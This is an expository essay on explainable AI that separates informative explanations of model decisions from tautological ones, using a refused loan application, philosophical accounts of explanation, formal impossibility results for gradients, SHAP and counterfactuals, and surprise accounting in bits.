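# Telling informative explanations of model decisions from tautological ones

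## What it means for an explanation to say nothing new

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of computer science concerned with giving people reasons for the decisions of machine-learning models. A training procedure sets a model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, from past examples, and nobody can read the reason for a single decision directly from those numbers. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models, and the people affected want to know why a decision was made. An explanation, in the broad sense, is any output offered as the reason for a model's decision. Much of the debate in the field concerns whether explanations are true, but a true explanation can still leave its reader knowing no more about the model than before.

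### One refusal and four explanations

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of €10,000. Her form shows an income of €30,000 a year, debts of €9,000, fourteen months in her present job and two late card payments. The bank's model turns the form into a score of 560, and the bank refuses every application that scores below 600. She asks why, and she might get any of these answers:

- "Your score was too low."
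- "We took into account your income, your debts, your time in your job and your payment record."
- "You have been in your job for only fourteen months, so your income may not be secure." An employee wrote this after reading the form and the refusal, without looking at the model.
- "With debts of €6,000 or less and everything else the same, you would have got the loan."

The answer about the score restates the output, because under the bank's rule "too low" and "refused" are the same fact. The list restates the input, which she supplied herself. The employee's story uses common sense about jobs and loans to connect one line of the form to the refusal. It does not depend on the model, and the employee would have written the same sentence if the bank had decided by tossing a coin. These three explanations are tautological because they only restate the input, the output or their pairing. She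 learns something about the model only from the answer about reversing the decision.

Being empty is a different fault from being false. The employee's story may happen to be true, if the model does penalise short employment. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis treats that as a separate defect, in which the information is correct "but not thanks to the explainer". The answer about reversal may be false, if debts of €6,000 would bring her score only to 590. It would then be a bad explanation but not an empty one, because it commits the bank to a claim that she or an auditor can check by submitting the altered form.

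The employee's story also explains borrowers rather than the model. Van Deemter (2023), in *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models*, distinguishes explaining something in the world from explaining a piece of software, and gives the example of a model that grades student essays very badly but highlights the passages that weighed most in each grade. The highlights may help a developer repair the model, but nobody can learn from them what makes an essay good, because the grades do not reflect quality. The employee's story has the opposite limitation. It may be a sound account of why people in new jobs fall behind on loans, but it contains nothing about the model.

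Explanations of real models are mostly attributions, rationales or readings of internal states. An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output, for instance minus 50 points for the debts and plus 20 for the income. Methods differ in how they compute the scores. According to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), a gradient explanation measures how steeply the output changes with each input, while SHAP, a popular method rooted in game theory, adds up the difference that one input makes when it joins each possible subset of the others. A rationale is an explanation in ordinary language, written by the model itself or by a separate text generator. A reading of internal states describes what happens in the network between input and output, for example by attaching the label "late payments"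 to a pattern of activity that appears when a form mentions them. Any of these can be empty. An attribution can cover the whole form, a rationale can rephrase the refusal, and a label such as "loan application" names only what anyone could see in the input.

### Faithful, plausible and informative

Researchers have mostly judged explanations by qualities other than informativeness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and they complain that many papers conflate the two. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible rationales, but there is no guarantee that they are faithful. Confusing the two is most dangerous when someone acts on the explanation. Their example is a judge who sees a model's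 prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation attached to it for the model's actual reasoning.

They also reject human judgments of faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They don't accept better performance by users as evidence either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the model at the right times and do better at their task, even though every highlight misdescribed the model's reasoning.

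The recipient of an informative explanation also learns something about the model that the input, the output and background knowledge did not already supply. An explanation can be faithful without achieving this. For example, "Your score was too low" is faithful because the score was below 600 and the refusal followed from it.

The explanation "your score was too low" would also do very well in the usual tests. Jacovi and Goldberg sort tests of faithfulness by the assumptions behind them. Some researchers check whether two models that make the same decisions receive the same explanation. They would here, because the sentence depends only on the decision. Others check whether similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations, and every refused applicant gets this one. In forward simulation, a person sees the input and the explanation but not the model, and has to say what the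 model decided. Nobody who reads "your score was too low" will guess "approved". The list of everything on the form would easily pass an erasure test, which researchers often use to check attributions. They delete the parts of the input that the attribution ranks highest and expect the output to change, or they keep only those parts and expect it to stay the same. If the attribution marks the whole form, keeping the marked parts changes nothing, and deleting them removes the entire input.

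Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and must differ from it on some inputs. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of it instead. That is sensible, but ranking explanations by faithfulness alone favours those that assert almost nothing, because they have fewer chances of being wrong. Günther and colleagues also ask what stops a method from "stating obvious trivialities" that are correct but irrelevant. Under their formal definition, a non-trivial explanation must rule out at least one function that the model could have been. Their concern is also practical, since Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act already establishes a right to an explanation.

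### The dormitive virtue

Philosophers have argued about empty explanations since the seventeenth century. Their standard example is a joke from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which doctors at a staged examination ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep. He replies in mock Latin that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The doctors applaud and admit him to the profession.

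In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Taylor sorts out philosophers' objections to this answer. Many of them stem from the charge that it is circular. To have a dormitive virtue is simply to put people to sleep reliably, so the candidate has only restated what needed explaining. Joseph Glanvill, in 1665, called the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". A defender can reply that the virtue is a real thing in the opium, distinct from the sleep it causes, but then the answer is mysterious instead of circular, because nobody knows what sort of thing the virtue is. Other critics object that the answer leaves out the mechanism. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which bind to receptors in the brain, and a doctor could make use of that knowledge. The bank's score has much the same problems. If "your score was too low" means only that the bank refused,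 it is circular, and if the score measures something, the applicant has no idea what.

The candidate's answer does carry some information, though. Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and that a statement does this if it rules out at least one hypothesis about that history. In his example of such a hypothesis, opium is inert and the merchants who sell it know this, so they watch for patients who take it and secretly give them a real sleeping drug. "Dormitive virtue" rules out both this trick and coincidence, because it attributes the sleep at least partly to something in the opium itself. Taylor makes the related point that the answer directs attention to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings. In the same way, "your score was too low" rules out a lost file, a freeze on new lending and a clerk who overrode the model,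 so an applicant who suspected the clerk would learn something from it.

An explanation can therefore be more or less empty, depending partly on what the recipient already knows. Lewis lists the ways an act of explaining can go wrong. The information may be false, or true but weak, excluding few of the possible histories. It may also be "stale news" that the recipient already had, or answer a question the recipient wasn't asking. The answer about the score is weak for everybody and stale for anyone who knows that the bank scores its applicants. The answer about reversal is much stronger, but it would be stale news to an engineer who had just run the altered form through the model. Lewis adds that the same faults can occur when telling someone about other things, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network.

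Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that the standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks too, and that an explanation which is poor or hard to grasp is still an explanation. On their view, people facing a complex network lack understanding, not an explanation. One of the standard accounts treats an explanation as a valid deduction of the event from laws and facts. A printout of the bank's whole model, with all the arithmetic that leads from the applicant's form to 560, would seem to come close to that. They may well be right that both the printout and the one-line answer count as explanations, but this leaves open what an applicant learns from either, since the printout contains more than she can follow and the one-line answer contains too little information.

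Circularity is not a reliable sign that an explanation is empty either. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, points out that the speed at which a galaxy recedes explains the red shift in its light, even when the red shift is an essential part of the evidence for that speed. The circularity is harmless because the recession and the red shift are separate facts. Similarly, an applicant can infer from her refusal that her debts were too high, then explain the refusal by those debts, and her conclusion has consequences for her next application. She doesn't have to know why the bank cares about debts. Lipton notes that almost any answer to a "why" question invites another, and that an answer can explain something without having been explained itself.

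### Why this rather than that

How much an answer contributes also depends on the exact question. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that a why-question carries a set of alternatives, usually unstated. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "rather than some other fruit" or "rather than give it back to Eve". Adam's hunger explains why he did not give the apple back, but not why he chose it over other fruit. Another example is paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers do not, his untreated syphilis is a good answer. If the comparison is with the other members of his country club, who all have untreated syphilis too, that answer is worthless, and there may be no other answer.

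Lipton's *Making a Difference* offers a rule for answering a contrastive question: look for a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the comparison case. A drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India has one when another country with the same drought does not. The government's failure to build up food reserves might explain that. By this rule, the bank's list doesn't explain the refusal, because the bank considered income, debts, employment and payment record for every applicant, approved or refused. The rule also shows that a reason that answers one question may not answer another with a different comparison. The applicant's debts may explain why the bank refused her rather than approved her, but not why her colleague with the same debts got a loan. That requires another reason, perhaps the late payments.

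More detail does not always help. Lipton imagines God giving the owner of a car that belches black smoke a complete deduction of the smoke from laws and conditions. Many of the causes in the deduction also make the car run normally, so removing one might only stop the engine. To repair the car, the owner needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally. Telling the loan applicant what would reverse the decision helps in the same way. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and Günther and colleagues credit the method to a 2017 paper by Wachter and others.

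Van Fraassen also sketches a way to grade an answer, which is to take what the listener knows, leave out the fact that needs explaining, and see how the answer shifts the odds between that fact and its alternatives. In his example with a thousand possible outcomes, the actual outcome and nine others each start with a probability of 0.099, and the rest have negligible probabilities. After the answer, the actual outcome has a probability of 0.090 and every other about 0.001. The answer is good even though it lowers the actual outcome's probability, because that outcome was tied with nine others and is now nearly a hundred times as likely as any alternative.

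Van Fraassen says he is less confident in this part of his theory than in the rest, and the loan example shows one reason for caution. The theory gives the highest marks to an answer that implies the fact being explained, so it would rate "the score was below the limit" very highly as an explanation of a refusal. To exclude such answers, van Fraassen has to rely on a separate requirement of relevance, which the context of the question supplies. Taylor notes that even van Fraassen does not allow an answer to repeat the content of the question.

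### Three criteria

Any method that grades an explanation only by how well it fits the decision it came with has the same weakness. The main proposals for avoiding this are to test whether the explanation predicts decisions on counterfactual inputs, whether it improves on a baseline, and whether it can tell rival hypotheses apart.

A counterfactual input is a changed version of the original, such as the same form with debts of €5,000. In the test, a predictor, who can be a person or another model, receives the explanation and predicts what the bank's model will do with the changed form. Neither "Your score was too low" nor the list helps with this prediction. The answer about reversal implies that the bank's model will approve the changed form. The employee's story at least suggests that several more years in the job would have secured the loan, and the test shows the story is false if the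 model would still have refused.

A recipient may predict correctly without the explanation, however, since almost everyone expects lower debts to help. We therefore also need a baseline, which is what the recipient could predict or say without the explanation. The uplift is the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation. Suppose a predictor using only common sense gets 80 of 100 altered forms right. If the predictor still gets 80 right after reading the employee's story, the uplift is zero. If the answer about reversal raises the number to 90, the uplift is ten percentage points.

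Telling rival hypotheses apart is a stricter version of Lewis's test, because the explanation has to exclude an account that someone seriously considers, not just a far-fetched one like a conspiracy of opium merchants. Suppose an auditor wonders whether the bank's model penalises the amount of debt or the ratio of debt to income. The best of the four answers, that cutting the debts to €6,000 would reverse the decision, fits both accounts because the cut also lowers the ratio. To decide between them, the auditor needs an explanation that implies what would happen to an applicant with twice the income and twice the debts.

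## Theory: which functions an explanation rules out

Lewis's condition that an explanation must exclude at least one hypothesis can be stated mathematically, which lets researchers prove that whole families of explanations fail. Few papers in the field define their aims so precisely. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined what explanations should achieve. Günther and colleagues give a definition and use it to prove that readers learn nothing about a sufficiently complex model from most popular kinds of explanation.

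### Before and after the explanation

A model is a function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Call the bank's function f and the applicant's form x₀. She does not know f, but her background knowledge limits it to some class F, for instance all the functions that a certain training method can produce. When she learns her score, she can discard every function that would have given her a different one. When she receives the explanation, she can also discard the functions for which that explanation would be wrong. This leaves two sets, one inside the other:

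- P, the functions in F that agree with f on the score at x₀;
- E, the functions in P that also share the explanation at x₀.

An explanation is trivial if E and P are the same set. "Your score was 560" is faithful but trivial, because every function in P gives her that score. The employee's story about job security is trivial too, and so is the output of a program that highlights the largest number on each form, since neither depends on f.

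An explanation that rules out only a few functions is still not very informative. Suppose the applicant knows that the model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about single entries on the form, where each path of answers leads to a fixed score. Small changes to a form almost never alter a tree's output, so the slope at x₀ is almost always zero. If the bank reports a slope of zero, she can rule out the trees that have a threshold at exactly her income or exactly her debts, but she still doesn't know how the model works.

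Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if E is less complex than P, and they measure complexity by the ability to fit random labels. Draw n forms at random and toss a coin to label each of them +1 or −1. Then look for the function in the set that matches the labels best, where the match is the average of each output multiplied by its label. The mean of this best match over many draws is the Rademacher complexity of the set:

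Rₙ(S) = mean of [ the largest value, over all g in S, of (σ₁g(x₁) + … + σₙg(xₙ)) / n ]

Here the σ's are the coin tosses. A set with a single function has complexity zero, because a fixed function agrees with coin tosses as often as it disagrees, on average. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the set contains a function for every labelling, the complexity is 1. An explanation that leaves the complexity unchanged has not limited what the model might do with other applicants. In the theorems below, "informative" means only that an explanation reduces this complexity.

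### A straight line and a line with ripples

Suppose the score depends only on debts, and the applicant knows that the relationship is a straight line. She scored 560 with debts of €9,000, so P contains the lines through that point. Assume that no line can be steeper than 20 points per €1,000, and that other applicants' debts are spread evenly between zero and €18,000. For a single random applicant, the best-matching line always has the maximum slope, up or down. Applicants' debts differ from €9,000 by an average of €4,500, so the complexity of P is 4.5 × 20, or 90 points.

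Now the bank explains that, at her level of debt, the score falls at a rate of 40 points for every extra €3,000. Only one line with that slope passes through the known point. The complexity of E is zero, and she can work out the score for any amount of debt. At €6,000, for example, the score is 600.

Next, suppose she knows only that the graph is smooth and stays within one point of some straight line. The model's score could then rise by 10 points per €1,000 of debt, with a ripple that moves it up and down by half a point about every €135. If the ripple is falling at €9,000, it is steep enough to make the slope there match the one the bank reported. This model fits everything the applicant has heard, but under it, cutting her debts to €6,000 would lower her score to about 530.

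The proof generalises this trick. For any random sample of forms with random labels, consider the function in P that matches the labels best. The sample almost certainly doesn't include x₀, so there is a small gap around x₀ with no sampled form in it. One can bend the function inside this gap until its slope at x₀ equals the reported one. The new function belongs to E and matches the labels just as well, so E and P have the same complexity. The argument covers the class of all differentiable functions with bounded outputs, and a variant covers all polynomials. Adding more explanations of the same kind does not reduce the complexity, because one can bend the function in the same way around each applicant, even if there are a thousand.

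The ripples changed what the applicant could rule out beforehand, but not the bank's model or its explanation. Informativeness therefore depends on the class F as well as the explanation, and more background knowledge can make the same explanation more or less informative. The slope is informative if she knows that the graph is a straight line, and uninformative if she has to allow for ripples. If she already knew the slope of every line in the class, the slope would be trivial, which is the formal counterpart of Lewis's "stale news".

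### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues find much the same division for explanations that draw on far more of the model's behaviour than a slope does. The slope's failure may not seem surprising, because a slope depends on a tiny region around one form.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, any polynomial | a function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
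| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, any continuous function |

SHAP adds up differences in the model's average output when some of the applicant's entries stay fixed and the others vary as they do in the population. Her SHAP scores sum to the gap between her output and the overall average. If she scores 560 and the average applicant scores 610, they sum to minus 50. With four entries on the form, she receives four SHAP scores, which depend on fifteen averages she does not know, each for a different subset of fixed entries. Apart from the overall average, these averages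 involve only forms that share at least one entry exactly with hers. A deep enough tree can put each of the sampled forms into a leaf so small that it contains no form sharing an entry with hers, and can then fit any labels without changing her SHAP scores.

SHAP explanations are uninformative even for models that add up a separate function of each entry, if those functions can be deep trees. SHAP recovers each entry's contribution in such models exactly, but only at the applicant's own values. An applicant with debts of €9,000 learns what that amount contributes, but nothing about what €8,900 would contribute.

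An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant's form, such as "with two or more late payments and debts above €8,000, the bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants". If the tree can be arbitrarily deep, the 5 per cent of exceptions can lie anywhere, including on every form that somebody samples. If a rule has no exceptions, every function in E must give the same decision on all the forms it covers. Such rules are hard to obtain. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes explanations that guarantee a decision as "frequently too large to be practical", and according to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), the original Anchors program approaches its probabilistic guarantees only heuristically.

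How much a counterfactual explanation rules out depends on whether the altered form is the nearest one that would reverse the decision. If it is, every form closer to the applicant's must receive the same decision as hers, so the explanation again fixes the model's decisions across a region. In practice, programs stop at the first nearby form they find with a different decision. That fixes the model's decision at only one more point, and a flexible function can match it while varying as freely as before elsewhere.

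### What would make them informative

Günther and colleagues began by conjecturing that only simple functions have useful explanations of this kind for every input. An earlier blog post, *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), discusses a similar difficulty. An extended form of SHAP also scores combinations of inputs and recovers a function exactly if it includes the largest combination on which the function depends. But four inputs have 15 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so nobody could read the result for a complex model.

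What counts as simple depends on the explanation. For gradients, the class must limit how fast the slope changes as well as how steep it is, because a limit on steepness alone still allows the slope to change abruptly. For trees, a limit on depth works because it limits the number of leaves. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves. The applicant's own decision uses one of them and a counterfactual uses another, so the explanation rules out some labellings that a tree could otherwise have fitted.

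A developer who cannot promise a simple model could promise more about the explanation. Suppose the bank reports the slope and also promises that, within €4,000 of the applicant's current debts, the slope changes by no more than one point per €1,000 for every €1,000 of debt. It follows by calculus that with debts of €5,000 her score would be between 605 and 621, high enough for approval. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation locally stable. They prove that it is informative for the class of all differentiable functions of limited steepness, whereas the gradient alone is not. They doubt that current methods could satisfy regulators, such as those applying Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, without a similar guarantee.

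Somebody would have to check the promise. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor, or a group of users, who pool decisions and explanations and test them for consistency. They prove upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes. A promise about the model's class is sometimes easier to refute. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a rule that treats incomes above €50,000 as favourable for one gender and unfavourable for the other. No linear model can represent that pattern, so if a firm's explanations display it, the firm's model is not the linear one it declared. (The currency is immaterial to the example.)

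### Inferring behaviour from an attribution

The applicant wants to know whether less debt would raise her score, and may not care about the complexity of a class of functions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this kind of question as a statistical test. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near x₀, for instance that its output rises as an input increases, or that it falls.

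Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over some set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a comparison input to the actual one. For any such method and any rule for reading its scores, the guaranteed rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses add up to at most 100 per cent, the same total a user would get by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

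The reason is easy to see in a model that uses only debts. Completeness requires the attribution for debts to equal the applicant's score of 560 minus the average score. If the average is 610, the attribution is minus 50, whatever the graph does near €9,000. One bank's score could fall with debt at that point and another's could rise, and both could still average 610 if each bank adjusted the scores of applicants with very different debts. Linearity extends the argument to forms with many entries, because the model may still use only debts. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near x₀ and any attribution, some model has both. Their result requires a model class rich enough to contain certain functions made of a few straight pieces, a condition that ordinary neural networks easily meet.

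Plain gradients do better here. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user can tell from them whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. This is consistent with the finding that gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions, because a neighbourhood that small will almost never contain another applicant. Knowing the model's behaviour inside it therefore doesn't reduce how well the functions consistent with the gradient can fit random labels.

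They also recommend a more direct approach, running the model on altered inputs. If its output cannot change faster than a known rate, they can calculate how many runs a user needs. For example, a model's output might move by at most one unit per unit of input, and a user might be looking for an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By their formula, five random trials would detect the effect of a single input more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten inputs together would take about 20,000 trials. The applicant's question about her debts involves a single input, so a few trials could answer it if the bank lets her run them.

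### Do the theorems describe trained networks?

Training a bank's network on real data may well produce a smoother function than the ones in the proofs. An attribution could then be a good guide in practice, even without a guarantee.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 examples. For each example, they varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether higher or lower values raised the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the direction little better than chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and two related local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image test was severe because each input was a single pixel, and the networks were small by today's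 standards. Still, SHAP's poor results on ordinary tabular data are hard to attribute to unusual functions.

The more ordinary cause is that SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, while she is asking how she compares with herself at a lower level of debt. These are different contrastive questions, and there is little reason to expect one number to answer both. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate this with the functions axⁿ − x, which have no ripples, where a is drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, and for a suitable set of comparison inputs, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

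Later work finds that explanations can fail even when the function isn't complex. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, can't reliably detect locally important inputs, even when the inputs are independent and the computation is exact. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can't represent certain very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, but scores for whole groups can. Using a simple model therefore doesn't always solve the problem. It makes an explanation informative in the technical sense, but the explanation can still be wrong about the question someone wants to ask.

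Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, raise a different problem with correlated inputs. When they retrained models on the same data with a different random seed, the SHAP ranking of inputs was unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In their lending example, income is the main factor in about half the training runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. They prove that in such cases no ranking of all the inputs can both reflect each model and stay the same after retraining. But an unstable ranking can still be informative. If every model trained on the data received the same ranking, anyone who knew the data and the training method would learn nothing from it. An applicant who reads that income was the main factor learns something about this particular network, though perhaps nothing about the bank's lending policy.

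Some evidence is more hopeful. Günther and colleagues note that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers tend to look like noise, while people can often make sense of the gradients of classifiers trained to resist small disturbances. Other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. So a model can be simple in the way that gradient explanations require and still perform a difficult task.

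### Complexity as a measure of knowledge

The framework could in principle take training into account, because F can be any class, including the functions that a given procedure produces from given data. Günther and colleagues have not proved their results for a class that specific. Even then, the definition would ignore how probable each function in F is. The complexity depends only on the function that best matches each labelling, so an explanation counts as uninformative if it leaves one matching function for each labelling, however bizarre those functions are. A person with ordinary beliefs about banks would consider the rippled model very improbable, so the reported slope would rightly shift her expectations. Van Fraassen grades answers by how much they change the odds, which captures this shift, but the Rademacher measure does not.

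The measure also depends on the choice of forms to sample. The bank's best answer, that debts of €6,000 or less would have reversed the decision, applies only to forms that match the applicant's in every other entry. If the entries vary continuously, as the theorems assume, a randomly drawn applicant will almost never have exactly her income, so the answer constrains none of the sampled forms. Günther and colleagues mention that counterfactuals that change a single input are uninformative about large classes. But the applicant might submit a form next month that differs only in her debts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by its value to someone who has a decision to make. By that standard the answer is good for the applicant, but it is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats everybody else.

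Another weakness of the positive results is that an explanation counts as informative even if it reduces complexity only slightly. The slope determines a straight line completely, and it remains informative under any finite limit on how fast slopes may change. The rippled model satisfies such a limit, but one about 1,100 times as loose as the limit the bank promised. The looser limit alone would allow the score at debts of €5,000 to differ from the forecast by almost 9,000 points. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say how much information an explanation transmits or how much a user needs. They consider their condition necessary but not sufficient, since a person may fail to extract the information an explanation contains.

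The negative results hold up better against these objections if they are read as claims about guarantees. If an auditor knows only that the model is a differentiable function, she cannot get a guarantee about another applicant from a gradient, however skilled she is at reading it. Any confidence she has must come from other knowledge about the model, which a developer can be asked to state and defend.

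Some researchers have started to use a quantity instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats LIME and KernelSHAP, the usual program for estimating SHAP scores, as attempts to receive a message by running the model on partly masked inputs. It measures an explanation's complexity by entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single it out from all the candidates. Each run supplies a limited amount of information, and if the explanation requires more than the runs can supply, every method will almost certainly fail to recover it exactly. The experiments also showed a range in which the runs supplied enough information but the regression methods behind LIME and KernelSHAP still did not find the explanation.

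## Theory: counting in bits how much an explanation explains

A printout of all the arithmetic behind the applicant's score is the opposite extreme from "your score was too low". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a record the "straightforward explanation" of a network's output. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of networks through their internal workings.) Every network has one for every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

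Under Günther and colleagues' definition, however, a printout of the whole model would be as informative as possible, because it leaves only one candidate function. To separate the printout from a useful explanation, a measure has to penalize length as well as reward fit.

### Short proofs and long proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied length and fit on small networks. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, reached an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent, and then looked for proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with an argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation.

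At one extreme, a proof can establish that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which requires no calculation and is true of any network. At the other extreme, a researcher can run the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. It repeats the straightforward explanation for every input, and a reader who worked through it would still not know how the network finds the largest number.

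To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues examined the weights. The network's attention to a number in the sequence rises about 3.4-fold for each step up in size and hardly depends on the number's position. The network then copies the numbers that receive the most attention into its output. Part of this account let them check only sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network of this design that gets those right must also get the more varied sequences right. The proof takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average. Using the whole account reduced the proof to about two million operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2 per cent.

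The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the account leaves out, so small errors can add up. Gross and colleagues could replace one large table of weights with a simplified version and lose little. But when they simplified each of the smaller tables it is built from and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

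They also found that proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks that matched the simplified account more closely. Faithfulness and brevity are therefore separate quantities here, and a researcher can measure both. But the networks had a single layer, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about them.

### Surprise as a common unit

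The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation that funded the project, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes an alternative called a heuristic explanation. The researcher assumes that a network's parts have no special relationship until someone points one out, whereas a proof must allow for every possible interaction between them. People reason this way when they guess that one in ten digits of π is a zero, a guess they can revise if a pattern turns up. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

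ARC then measures both length and fit in bits of surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one head from a fair coin is worth one bit and ten heads in a row are worth ten. The quality of an explanation depends on a sum, and lower is better:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts how many of the facts it relies on could easily have been different. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows those facts.

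### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves receive the same eight inputs. In each half, seven gates, each AND or OR, merge the eight values into one, with NOT gates scattered along the way. A final OR gate combines the results of the two halves. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

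Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as uncertain as a fair coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR gate. Stating this takes one bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Over 256 cases that comes to 106.25 bits, and the bit for the gate brings the total to 107.25.

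The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, making 15 pairs. In the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. The halves therefore start with opposite values. The results remain opposite where an AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other, but the relationship disappears where the two gates are the same. Someone who hasn't compared the gates should expect each layer to halve the correlation, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. That raises the chance that the last gate outputs TRUE from 75 to 78.125 per cent. Describing the 15 pairs takes 15 bits and reduces the remaining surprise by 15.08, so the total falls only slightly, to 107.17.

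The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, which describe how to negate a logical formula, the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. This pattern takes seven bits to specify, one for each pair of gates, and leaves no remaining surprise.

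| What the explanation notices | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates is a true and specific fact about the circuit, but on its own it is worth less than a tenth of a bit. It is useful only when combined with the other pattern, so a researcher who scored each observation separately would have discarded it.

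A total below 23 bits is unlikely here. The circuit's designer chose the gates in the top half at random, copied them in negated form and joined the halves with an OR gate, so any further pattern would be a coincidence. For other systems, ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to look for a better explanation.

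### When a lookup table counts as an explanation

Suppose someone explains the circuit by listing all 256 combinations of inputs with their outputs. Each output could have been FALSE, so the list takes 256 bits to state and leaves no surprise. The explanation is tautological in a precise sense, because stating it takes as many bits as the surprise it removes, and the total is the same as with no explanation.

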